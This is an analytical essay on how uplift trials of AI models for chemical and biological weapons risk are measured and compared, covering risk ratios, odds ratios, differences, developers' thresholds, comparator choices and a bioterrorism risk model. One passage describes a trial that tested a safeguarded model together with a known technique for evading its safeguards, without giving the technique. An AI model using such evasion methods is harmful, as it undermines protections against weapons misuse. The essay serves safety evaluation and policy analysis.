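Doi and colleagues argue in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022) that clinical research should replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio, because the odds ratio does not depend on the baseline. They consider the danger of misreading it trivial, since researchers can convert the final result into risks, but the "4.16× more accurate" claim suggests that researchers don't always do so. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) repeats their main point, that a risk ratio can't stay constant across widely varying baselines because it has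 a maximum.

That point is correct, as the impossible entries in the tables show. It proves that the risk ratio must sometimes change, but gives no reason to think that the odds ratio stays constant. Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, accuse Doi and colleagues of circular reasoning for assuming a model in which the odds ratio is constant and then showing that it is constant in that model.

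In *Controversy and Debate* (2022), the critics Xiao, Chen and colleagues also examined 40,243 meta-analyses from the Cochrane database and found that odds ratios tended to be higher in studies with lower baselines. In a later comparison of 20,198 meta-analyses, Xiao and colleagues found that which of the two ratios varied less with the baseline depended on the setting. Chance may explain some of this variation, because a control group that has few events by luck makes the baseline look low and the odds ratio look high. Still, the evidence supports the critics' conclusion that no measure carries over everywhere better than it supports the claim that one does.

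When a study mixes people of different ability, the odds ratio for the whole group can also be lower than the odds ratio within each subgroup. Suppose half the participants start at a 5% success rate and half at 50%, and AI multiplies the odds of success by 3.9 in both halves. Success in the whole group rises from 27.5% to about 48%, an odds ratio of only 2.5. Doi and colleagues argue that this is an expected property of odds ratios and not a bias. But someone who applied the 2.5 to either half would underestimate the effect.

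When success is rare, the long argument over which of the two ratios to use hardly matters. If 0.1% of people succeed without AI, the two ratios predict that 0.34% and 0.39% will succeed with it. The important choice is whether to use one of these ratios or to use either the difference or the ratio of failures, which give nearly the same prediction as each other.

### Counting the failures

The case for a ratio of failures goes back to a 1958 paper by the biostatistician Mindel Sheps. She argued that researchers should compare the people who have the event when a treatment prevents it, and the people who don't when a treatment causes it. Huitfeldt and colleagues explain why with the example of penicillin, which causes a severe allergic reaction in a few people. Suppose that a certain share of people, *b*, have genes that make them react to the drug. Some people would have a severe reaction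 to something else anyway, with probability *p*₀. If these two things are unrelated, and penicillin never prevents a reaction, a patient on penicillin avoids a reaction only by avoiding both causes:

1 − p₁ = (1 − p₀) × (1 − b)

Dividing both sides by 1 − *p*₀ shows that the share of people without a reaction is 1 − *b* times as large with the drug as without it, whatever the baseline. The risk ratio, however, changes with the baseline, because the drug adds roughly the same number of reactions whether other causes are common or rare.

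The choice of which ratio to hold constant can change a medical decision considerably. One study found that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. A doctor who applied that ratio to a patient with an unusually high baseline risk of 1% would predict a risk of 3.2%. If the doctor instead assumed that the vaccine changes the chance of not getting myocarditis by the same ratio for every patient, the predicted risk would be about 1.003%.

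When the event is rare, the difference is also almost the same in both groups, which is why some specialists advise doctors to use "relative benefits and absolute harms". Colnet and colleagues also see advantages in the difference, because researchers can apply it to another group if they know how the two groups differ in the characteristics that change the treatment's effect, rather than in everything that affects the outcome. They add that for yes-or-no outcomes this works only at some baselines.

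Because AI assistance causes successes, this reasoning would favour a prediction of more than 12% over one of 0.34% if AI provided everything needed to succeed to a fixed share of the people who would otherwise fail. Penicillin can cause an allergic reaction in a susceptible patient with little else in place. But an AI model doesn't supply a laboratory, materials or manual skill, and people who are very unlikely to succeed without AI may lack several of these at once.

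### Which barrier does AI remove?

Suppose success requires both enough knowledge, which AI can improve, and everything else, such as equipment and practical skill, which it can't. Suppose too that having one is unrelated to having the other, so the chance of success is the probability of having enough knowledge multiplied by the probability of having everything else. The figures in the table are invented.

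| Group | Enough knowledge without AI | Enough knowledge with AI | Everything else | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the study | 10% | 34% | 50% | 5% | 17% |
| People who lack equipment and practical skill | 10% | 34% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.34% |
| People who lack only knowledge | 0.2% | 34% | 50% | 0.1% | 17% |

The second and third groups have the same baseline, but AI helps the third far more. People in the second group lack equipment and practical skill. Their risk ratio is 3.4, the same as the students', because AI improves their knowledge as much as it did the students' and their other obstacles remain. People in the third group lack only knowledge, so AI removes their one obstacle. With AI they succeed as often as the students did, 17% of the time, which makes their risk ratio 170 instead of 3.4. Even assuming the same absolute difference as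 for the students would underestimate AI's effect on this group.

The third row may overstate what AI can do because it assumes that people who know almost nothing benefit as fully as students do. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background to notice a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. If so, AI would raise their knowledge to less than 34%, and the result would lie between the two rows.

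The laboratory trial provides some evidence that the second row of the table is closer to reality than the third, since AI seems to have lowered some barriers but not others. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. The third row is more plausible for desk tasks, where people mostly need knowledge.

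Hong and colleagues also tested whether AI's effect on cell culture depended on people's previous experience of biology. They found no clear sign that it did, but the uncertainty interval was so wide that each additional standard deviation of experience could have cut AI's odds ratio by as much as two thirds or raised it by as much as a third. The participants were also all novices, so even a precise estimate would have covered only a narrow range of ability.

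Assuming that the ratio stays constant is reasonable when the people of concern differ from the study participants mainly in obstacles that AI can't affect. The assumption could be wrong by a factor of 50 when they differ mainly in knowledge. Xiao and colleagues recommend that medical researchers report how an effect varies with the baseline instead of choosing one measure and assuming that it is constant. To do this for uplift, researchers would need to recruit people with very different starting abilities and report each group's success rates with and without AI. This would be expensive because the groups with the lowest baselines need the most participants.

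## Do safety thresholds use ratios or differences, and compared with what?

AI developers have used both ratios and differences. In 2025, Anthropic judged one of its weapons uplift trials by a ratio, while Amazon's researchers published a rule in 2026 that requires a gain of a fixed number of points. Other developers describe their thresholds in words. The same result can meet a ratio threshold and miss a difference threshold, or the reverse, and changing the comparator can make a large effect disappear.

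### Anthropic's ratios

Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific background in obtaining, producing or deploying these weapons. This definition, which Anthropic quotes in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), contains no number.

For the planning trial described earlier, Anthropic had said that an uplift of 5 times would indicate significant additional risk. *Primers • Claude 4*, a set of online notes about the models, reports that Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable. Both figures are ratios of average marks. Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below both, but according to the notes, Anthropic thought it was "sufficiently close" to 2.8 that it could not rule out a need for ASL-3.

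That caution was sensible, because luck could easily have moved the result across the threshold. The control group averaged 25%. If it had averaged 22%, the ratio would have been almost 2.9, and in a group of nine, one person scoring 27 points lower would lower the average that much. Anthropic also had other evidence, including reports from outside testers that Opus 4 behaved unlike any model they had tried before. It released the model with ASL-3 safeguards while still undecided whether they were necessary.

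In principle, a developer could derive a ratio cut-off from a tolerable level of risk. If the yearly attack probability were 1 in a million without AI, and society would accept at most 2.8 in a million, the largest acceptable ratio would be 2.8. But this calculation needs a baseline probability, and Anthropic wrote in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". The calculation also assumes that attack probability rises in proportion to marks on a written plan, which is doubtful for the reasons given earlier. Any such cut-off therefore depends heavily on judgement.

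In another trial described in the safeguards report, Anthropic looked for statistically significant differences instead of using a ratio. The trial had 24 participants with scientific training but no biology experience, split into three groups of eight. One group had internet search, one had a model without safeguards, and one had a model with safeguards and a known technique for evading them. The group with the unsafeguarded model scored significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Anthropic concluded that the technique had removed much of the model's usefulness, and the large gap between the two AI-assisted groups supports this. But with only eight people per group, the lack of a significant difference between the safeguarded model and internet search doesn't rule out a moderate uplift.

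Some other tests in the 2025 system card have fixed score thresholds. Outside partners helped Anthropic set upper and lower bounds for six computational biology tests, and its models were clearly below the threshold on four of them. The models took these tests alone, so the scores measure what a model can do rather than how much it helps people.

By 2026, Anthropic had moved to two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Once a company assumes that a model is over the threshold for known weapons, much less depends on whether a trial of novices gives a result of 2.5 times or 5 times.

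### Amazon's 10% rule

The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues is much larger than Anthropic's trials. It had 527 participants (though the group sizes in the results add up to 531), who planned attacks with one of four types of weapon. The researchers use a difference to decide whether uplift is material, although they define material uplift as the "relative increase" in an attacker's capability over what public tools allow. "Relative" can simply mean "compared with". Under their rule, a gain is material if it is statistically significant and at least 10% of the metric's range. Experts rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage on 11-point scales, where 10% of the range is one point. They also estimated the chance of success from 0 to 100%, where 10% of the range is 10 percentage points.

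A gain on any one metric counts as uplift if it appears in both of two comparisons. The first is between people who planned with the model from the start and people who planned without it. The second is between the plans people made in six hours without the model and the same people's plans after they spent four hours on another day revising them with it. Nobody spent a second day revising without the model, so the second comparison counts any gain from the four extra hours alone as the model's effect. Requiring both comparisons makes it less likely that extra time alone will lead to a finding of uplift.

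The researchers add further criteria, and find overall uplift only if the model meets all of them. Experts must rate at least 10% of the sampled work as showing expert-level instruction. More than 70% of the plans must involve some scientific or technical instruction from the model. The experts' average estimates of success must also reach cut-offs that the researchers took from records of past plots. The table gives the results, with those cut-offs in brackets.

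| Weapon type | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivery | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

For nuclear plans, "delivery" means acquiring and smuggling material. A note in the paper gives a single cut-off of 70% for estimated success, but the verdicts match the separate cut-offs above. Technical and security experts both estimated the chances, and the researchers used the lower of the two groups' averages.

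Only the radiological plans met every criterion. Amazon then gave the model further safety training and updated its content filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

This verdict depended on material uplift and estimated success, because all four weapon types passed both criteria on instruction. The model gave technical instruction in at least 96% of plans of every type. In a database of past plots, attackers used an agent in 214 of 387 chemical cases (55%) but in only 3 of 42 radiological ones (7%). Oddly, the cut-off for delivery is therefore lowest for the weapon that past plotters have most often failed to use. Swapping the chemical and radiological cut-offs would have made the radiological plans fail and the chemical plans pass.

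This makes some sense, because a novice who does as well as people who plotted real attacks is a cause for concern. But these cut-offs apply to the success rate with AI, not to the gain from it, so a group without the model might reach them too.

The 10% rule can also miss a large relative increase when the chance of success is low. Technical experts gave the biological plans that people wrote with the model an average 7% chance of delivery, and the nuclear plans 8%. Even if plans written without the model had no chance, the gains would be only 7 and 8 percentage points. The model therefore could not meet the rule on the experts' estimate of whether the whole plan would work, however large the ratio, though it could still meet the rule on another metric, such as the accuracy of one stage.

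### Thresholds in words

Gupta and colleagues also compare their criteria with other developers' frameworks, mostly in versions from 2024 and 2025. They quote phrases such as "novice actors" and "expert knowledge" from OpenAI's framework. They quote Google DeepMind's framework on "medium resourced" actors and on uplift relative to a baseline. None of these phrases specifies an amount of uplift, either as a ratio or as a difference.

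In July 2025, few developers had a trial result that they could have compared with a numerical threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic's planning trial but no trials for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study the year before.

A threshold stated in words lets a company weigh trials, benchmarks and expert opinion together, which is useful when each is weak. But two companies could get the same result and disagree about whether it was "significant" without either breaking its own rule. Choosing a number before the trial makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away, which is one reason Gupta and colleagues want criteria settled in advance. The number could still be the wrong threshold, and a company can still design a trial in which it is hard to reach.

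### Three times or ten points?

Suppose one developer acts when a model at least triples the success rate in a trial, and another acts when a model raises it by at least 10 percentage points. If the rate rises from 1% to 4%, it has quadrupled but gained only 3 points, so only the first developer acts. If it rises from 40% to 55%, it has gained 15 points but is only about 1.4 times as high, so only the second developer acts.

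The next table gives the success rate with AI at which each rule takes effect.

| Baseline | 3-times rule | 10-point rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 3% | 11% |
| 5% | 15% | 15% |
| 25% | 75% | 35% |
| 40% | Impossible (120%) | 50% |

The two rules set the same threshold only when the baseline is 5%. The 3-times rule is stricter below that baseline, and the 10-point rule is stricter above it. A developer can therefore make the 3-times rule the more lenient one by choosing easier tasks, or the 10-point rule by choosing harder ones.

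The case for a ratio rule is strongest when the people of concern lack equipment and practical skill, because the ratio is then more likely than the difference to hold for them, as explained earlier. A ratio rule can also give an earlier warning on a hard task. Before a model raises success from 1% to 11%, earlier models may already have raised it to 4% or 8%, which is four or eight times the starting rate.

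A difference counts the extra people who succeed. If 1,000 people tried each task in the invented trials, AI would add 30 successes in the first and 150 in the second. A difference is also easier to measure precisely when few people succeed. The 10-point rule still works at baselines above one third, where tripling is impossible.

A developer who wants to act on both invented results needs both rules, and must accept more false alarms. Anthropic's planning trial shows how much can depend on the choice. Claude Sonnet 4 raised the average mark by 17 points and Opus 4 raised it by 38, so both gains are large enough for Amazon's 10% requirement, although neither model reached 2.8 times. (Amazon's rule would also require statistical significance and a gain in revised plans.)

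A developer must also decide whether to apply its rule to the estimate or to the upper end of the confidence interval. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the upper limits for the main outcome were a ratio of 2.62 and a gain of 6.9 points, both below the thresholds in this example. Opus 4 would exceed a cut-off of 2.8 if the developer used the upper end, because its interval extends to at least 3.7 on any of the usual readings of Anthropic's "±".

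A ratio rule also has to specify which ratio. The figure of 4.16 for novices' accuracy on biology questions is almost certainly an odds ratio. It would exceed a cut-off of 4, but the risk ratio of about 3.5 would not. Other researchers have repeated the figure without mentioning odds. Gupta and colleagues list it as an accuracy uplift, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate.

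### Compared with what?

The comparator can vary even within one company. Anthropic's 2025 policy referred to assistance that greatly increases an attacker's abilities "relative to other available tools". In a footnote to its safeguards report, Anthropic instead counts harm beyond what attackers could cause with the kinds of tools they had in 2023. When it announced the safeguards, the company said they were aimed at assistance "additive to what is already possible without large language models".

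These are three different standards. ChatGPT was already available in 2023, so the tools of that year include some help from language models. The two later descriptions stay fixed, whereas "other available tools" improve every year. If those tools include rival models, an unchanged AI model could be over the threshold one year and under it the next. Gupta and colleagues quote Meta's framework as including "existing AI" in its baseline, alongside textbooks and the internet.

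Reflection AI compares its model, Beam, mainly with other open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Under its framework, a model poses a "Limited" risk if it doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The company's trial therefore gave the comparison group Kimi K3. People with Beam scored 0.4 points on average, and people with Kimi K3 scored 6.6. Without the one high scorer mentioned earlier, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1.

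The comparator matters even more in Reflection AI's tests of models working alone. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Beam scored 61.0% and its closest open-weight rival scored 60.7%, a difference of 0.3 percentage points. But Beam's score was about twice the 31% needed to beat the median expert. These scores don't measure uplift, but the result of an uplift trial could depend just as much on the comparator.

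The argument for comparing a new model with existing ones is that a release decision can only affect what the new model adds. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with internet search, 14% with a model they can already download, and 15% with a new one. Withholding the new model would prevent a gain of only 1 percentage point, although its gain over internet search is 10 points. This assumes that attackers would find the existing model and be able to run it, which is more likely for a popular open-weight model than for one whose developer monitors its users or can withdraw it.

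The disadvantage is that the comparison carries over any mistake made in the earlier release. If Kimi K3 had given novices a large uplift, an equally helpful Beam could still have received a "Limited" rating. Every developer can also point to the others' models, so the industry as a whole could create a serious danger without any one release appearing to add much. A comparison with a fixed set of older tools avoids these problems and lets researchers follow the total effect of AI over time. But it ignores the newer tools attackers already have, so it overstates how much withholding one model would reduce the risk.

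Anthropic has also compared new models with its own earlier ones. In 2025, an expert who tested Opus 4 found that it could give some uplift in at least one area, but was about as capable as Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was far below the next threshold, ASL-4. In 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5, and applied ASL-3 safeguards. Such comparisons work well for deciding whether existing safeguards are still adequate, but they don't show how large the risk is unless the company has also measured the earlier model against a fixed reference point.

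### How small steps add up

Comparing each model only with the last can miss a large cumulative increase in risk. If 5% of people succeed without AI and each of five successive models raises the success rate to 1.3 times the previous rate, about 18.6% succeed with the fifth model, 3.7 times the rate without AI.

| Model | Success rate | Gain over previous model | Ratio to no AI | Gain over no AI |
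|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | | | |
| First | 6.5% | 1.5 points | 1.3 | 1.5 points |
| Second | 8.5% | 2.0 points | 1.7 | 3.5 points |
| Third | 11.0% | 2.5 points | 2.2 | 6.0 points |
| Fourth | 14.3% | 3.3 points | 2.9 | 9.3 points |
| Fifth | 18.6% | 4.3 points | 3.7 | 13.6 points |

After five steps, the success rate has risen by a factor of 1.3^5, or about 3.7. No model comes close to tripling its predecessor's success rate or raising it by 10 points, so a developer who compared each model only with the last would never act under either rule, even though the fifth model meets both when compared with no AI.

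Small trials would make this worse. Researchers would need roughly 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 5% to 6.5%, but only about 85 to have the same chance of detecting the full rise from 5% to 18.6%. A developer with groups of 100 could therefore accurately report "no significant difference" from the previous model at every step.

One solution is to divide participants into three groups: one with internet search only, one with the best existing model and one with the new model. For the fifth model in the table, such a trial would find a success rate about 1.3 times that with the fourth model and 3.7 times that with internet search only. The first ratio is relevant to whether to release the new model, and the second to how much danger AI has added in total. The extra group adds to the trial's cost, but neither comparison can replace the other.

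### Skilled and well-resourced groups

Most of these thresholds concern novices. Chan and colleagues argue that governments and similarly well-resourced groups may gain less from AI in relative terms because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they combine it with specialists, private data and advanced laboratories. They give no figures, but suppose that AI raises a lone novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4% and an organised group's from 40% to 52%. The novice's chance is then four times as high, a rise of 0.3 percentage points, and the group's is 1.3 times as high, a rise of 12 points.

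Whether helping novices or helping organised groups adds more successful attacks depends on how many attempts each makes. AI would add 3 successes to a thousand attempts by novices and 1.2 to ten attempts by organised groups. A group with better laboratories might also build a deadlier weapon, so "absolute significance" can refer to the damage as well as to the chance of success. Gains in percentage points are also limited by how likely success already is, since a programme that would succeed 95% of the time without AI can gain at most 5 points.

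Gupta and colleagues excluded people with medium or high skill, partly because they thought including them would mix existing expertise with uplift and inflate the measured effect. This reason is unconvincing for a trial with random assignment, since the control group would be equally skilled. Their better reason is that the question in most safety frameworks is whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat.

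But some thresholds concern experts. In its 2025 ASL-4 testing, Anthropic examined whether Opus 4 would help experts develop new biological threats. A 3-times rule would be useless if these experts already succeeded 40% of the time, because tripling that rate would exceed 100%. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately by user group and level of expertise. A developer that followed this advice could, for example, use a ratio for novices who rarely succeed and a difference for experts who often do.

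## How is a change in task success turned into a change in attack probability?

Analysts multiply the rate of task success by estimates of everything else an attack requires, including how many people try. In a 2025 model of lone attackers, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1% in a scenario where AI enables an extra 10 in 100 science graduates to make a virus. Only part of that rise comes from the graduates' improvement, and all of it depends on a guess about how often people would attempt such an attack.

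### Tripling one step

An attack needs somebody who wants to carry it out, several completed steps, and nobody to interrupt it. In an invented case, one person tries every ten years on average. Of those who try, 5% complete the laboratory work, 20% of that group complete the remaining practical steps, and the authorities stop half of the people who are left:

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or 0.05% a year

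Strictly, this is the expected number of successful attacks per year, but when it is this small, it nearly equals the probability of at least one.

If AI raises laboratory success from 5% to 15%, the yearly chance of an attack rises from 0.05% to 0.15%. Both figures triple, but the increase of 10 percentage points in laboratory success adds only 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance, because the other factors multiply to 0.01.

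Tripling task success triples the yearly chance of an attack only if the other factors stay fixed. If AI also doubles success at the practical steps, the yearly chance is six times as high, and if twice as many people try as well, it is twelve times as high. If only task success triples, but the authorities respond by stopping three quarters of the remaining attackers instead of half, the yearly chance rises by only 50%.

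For attack probability to rise in proportion to laboratory success, the people who complete the laboratory work with AI must also do as well at the later steps as those who complete it without AI. Suppose 100 people try. Without AI, 5 of them pass the laboratory stage, and because they are unusually capable, 3 of the 5 complete the later steps. With AI, another 10 pass the laboratory stage, but they are less capable and only 1 of them completes the later steps. Laboratory success has tripled, but the number who complete every step has risen only from 3 to 4.

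For these reasons, nobody can calculate attack probability from a trial result alone. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calls a direct mapping from AI capability to risk infeasible because the connections are too complex. In its method, experts assume that a given test task is the hardest an AI model can reliably do and estimate each factor in the chain on that basis.

### The parts of Righetti's model

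*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the research organisation GovAI, estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group makes a virus that causes an epidemic killing at least 10,000 people. It compares the risk at the time of writing with what the risk would be if two studies had given worrying results. The first is a trial in which AI enables 10 percentage points more science graduates to complete a demanding virus protocol within three months. The second is a study in which graduates with AI write attack plans that judges rate as satisfactory.

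The model divides potential attackers into people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. An arrow marks each estimate that changes in the AI case.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
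| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The number of people is the best supported of these figures. Righetti estimated it by scaling American data on degrees and wealth up to the whole world.

Laboratory success is much less certain. Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own field, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. His ranges for laboratory success are 5% to 50% for PhDs and 0.1% to 4% for graduates.

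Practical obstacles include getting materials, setting up a working laboratory and avoiding the police. Righetti looked at how often other difficult plots succeed: 10 of 48 lone attackers who sought a biological agent obtained one, 2 of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured the president, and 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. These success rates range from 6% to 78%, and it isn't obvious which plots are most like an attack with a virus.

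This factor describes people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, so Righetti set it higher than he would have for the whole population. He kept it the same in the AI case because he assumed that the newly capable people's lower natural ability would roughly cancel out AI's help with planning. The study of attack plans therefore helps define the AI case but does not raise this factor, even though it seems most relevant here.

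An attempt means at least a month of effort by someone who intends to use the virus as a weapon. The chance of an epidemic is the product of three further judgments. It comes to 16%, which Righetti rounds to 20%. Using 16% would lower the estimated risk by a fifth both with and without AI, so the ratio between the two risks would not change.

### Which group gains most?

The change in laboratory success looks very different on each scale. The last column multiplies the difference by the size of the group.

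| Group | Laboratory success | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio | Added capable people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20% → 40% | 2 | 20 points | 2.7 | 30,000 |
| Science graduates | 1% → 11% | 11 | 10 points | 12.2 | 2,000,000 |
| Others | 0.1% → 1% | 10 | 0.9 points | 10.1 | 1,800,000 |

PhDs have the largest difference, but they are so few that they account for less than 1% of the additional people who could make the virus. The others have the smallest difference but account for almost half. A gain of 0.9 percentage points would be almost impossible to detect in a trial of ordinary size, yet among 200 million people it would mean 1.8 million more who could make the virus.

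The ratio for the others is also sensitive to small changes in their baseline. One table in Righetti's report lists that baseline as 0.05% instead of 0.1%, which would double the ratio to 20 but raise the difference only from 0.9 to 0.95 percentage points.

Most of these people would still fail at the practical obstacles. After allowing for this, the model's median estimate of the number who could succeed rises about 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The chance of an epidemic rises by a smaller factor, because the added people are mostly in groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try.

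### The result on four scales

Righetti puts the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attack at 0.15% now (90% interval 0.02% to 1.40%) and 1.05% in the AI case (0.15% to 12.75%). He rounds the second figure to 1.0% in his abstract. If AI also helped attackers find a virus more likely to spread, his estimate would be 1.3%.

| Scale | Baseline | AI case | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | | | 7 times as high |
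| Difference | 0.15% a year | 1.05% a year | 0.9 percentage points more |
| Years with such an epidemic, per 1,000 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 9 more |
| Chance of at least one in ten years | 1.5% | 10.0% | 8.5 percentage points more |

The ten-year figures assume a constant yearly risk, and the counts per 1,000 years are judgments rather than observations.

Most of the uncertainty concerns factors that affect both cases, such as how often anybody tries, so the overlap between the two intervals doesn't mean that AI might make no difference in the model. If attempts are rarer than Righetti thinks, both figures are too high. The ratio is 7.5 between the lower ends of the intervals and about 9 between the upper ends, while the corresponding differences are 0.13 and 11.35 percentage points. These aren't proper limits for the ratio or the difference, but they show how much more the difference depends on the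 uncertain baseline than the ratio does.

### Recomputing the figure

Readers can check the result by multiplying the factors for each group and adding the groups together. For graduates in the AI case, the calculation is:

20,000,000 × 0.11 × 0.26 × 0.00000006 × 0.20 ≈ 0.0069, or 0.69% a year

| Group | Baseline | AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| Science graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% |
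| Others | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total | 0.16% | 1.13% |

The totals are close to the published 0.15% and 1.05%, but they don't match exactly because the published figures are medians from a Monte Carlo simulation. Righetti's simulation picked a random value for each factor from its range, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. The median of those results needn't equal the product of the factors' central values.

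The summary table at the front of the report almost certainly mislabels the row for practical obstacles. It gives 67%, 33% and 33% as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". If that were right, 33% of PhDs and 67% of everyone else would get through, and the attack probability in the AI case would be 2.4% a year, more than twice the published median. The detailed table for this factor has nearly the same numbers, 65%, 26% and 26%, but labels them success rates, and only that reading reproduces the published result.

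The mistake would be easy to miss, because the literal reading gives a baseline of 0.17%, close to the published 0.15%. But the literal reading lowers the figure for PhDs, who account for most of the baseline risk, and raises the figures for the groups that matter most in the AI case, so the ratio would be about 15 instead of 7.

### More skill or more attempts?

The assumed trial measures only the graduates' success in a laboratory. Righetti adds three changes: PhDs become twice as successful, others become ten times as successful, and graduates and others attempt attacks twice as often, because people who know that AI improves their chances may be more willing to try. The next table shows the result as each change is added to the earlier ones.

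| Change | Yearly chance | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1 |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% | 3.0 |
| PhDs' success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.59% | 3.7 |
| Others' success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.68% | 4.3 |
| Graduates and others try twice as often | 1.13% | 7.1 |

Uplift multiplies only the risk from the people it helps. Graduates contribute a fifth of the total risk at the start, so an elevenfold gain among them triples the total.

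The gains in skill together raise the risk to 0.68%, and the extra attempts account for the rest of the increase, about 0.45 percentage points. But if attempts doubled without any gain in skill, the risk would rise by only 0.04 points, to 0.20%. Extra attempts matter much more once many of the people making them can succeed, so there is no single correct way to divide the increase between skill and attempts. If AI had no effect on how often people tried, the ratio would be about 4 instead of 7.

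Applying the trial's ten-point gain to potential attackers may also overstate AI's effect. Participants in the trial have three months, but Righetti estimates that only about a third of those who would spend one month on such a project would continue for three. If AI raised success by ten points for that third and didn't help the others, laboratory success among graduates would rise by only about three points. The graduates' improvement alone would then raise the yearly risk to about 0.25% instead of 0.47%. The effect could be larger if AI also helped quickly enough to benefit people who would give up early.

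### What the reviewers estimated

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and gave their own estimates. The table shows group medians, with each group's median lower and upper limits in brackets.

| Source | Baseline | AI case | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.40%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 7 | 0.9 points |
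| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | 6 | 0.5 points |
| The six specialists | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) | 3 | 0.4 points |

The specialists and the full panel both estimate 0.6% for the AI case. Their baselines differ by only 0.1 percentage points, but that makes the ratio six for one group and three for the other. Someone who saw only the ratios would think the two groups disagreed much more than they do.

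The reviewers' broad agreement with Righetti is weaker support than it appears, because they read his reasoning and estimates before giving their own, which he acknowledges may have anchored them. The reviewers also disagreed considerably with each other, and on some factors one reviewer's whole range lay outside another's.

GovAI's web page for the report gives a different result, a rise of 0.1% to 0.6%, and presents it as the author's conclusion. Those figures match the reviewers' medians in the report.

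### The "fivefold" forecast

Journalists and researchers also often quote a forecast that AI could raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. It comes from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. More than three quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

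The survey asked for the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached various capabilities by early 2026. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. That makes the risk five times as high, or 1.2 percentage points higher, or equivalent to such an epidemic in 15 of every 1,000 years instead of 3. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

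"AI raises the risk fivefold" is a poor summary for three reasons. The 0.3% is a forecast for 2028 that allows for whatever AI people expected by then, so it isn't a baseline without AI. The question's condition is an AI model's score on a test, not a measured improvement in what people can do. And "human-caused" is broader than "attack", since the Institute states in a later survey that the term includes accidental releases.

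Accidents affect the ratio far more than the difference. If 0.2 of the 0.3 percentage points came from laboratory accidents that AI does not affect, the chance of an attack would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. That is 13 times as high, but the increase would still be 1.2 points.

The experts' forecasts also seem inconsistent with one another. The median forecast was 1.5% if AI matched virologists on a test, but 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, which seems far more dangerous. This is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact ratio.

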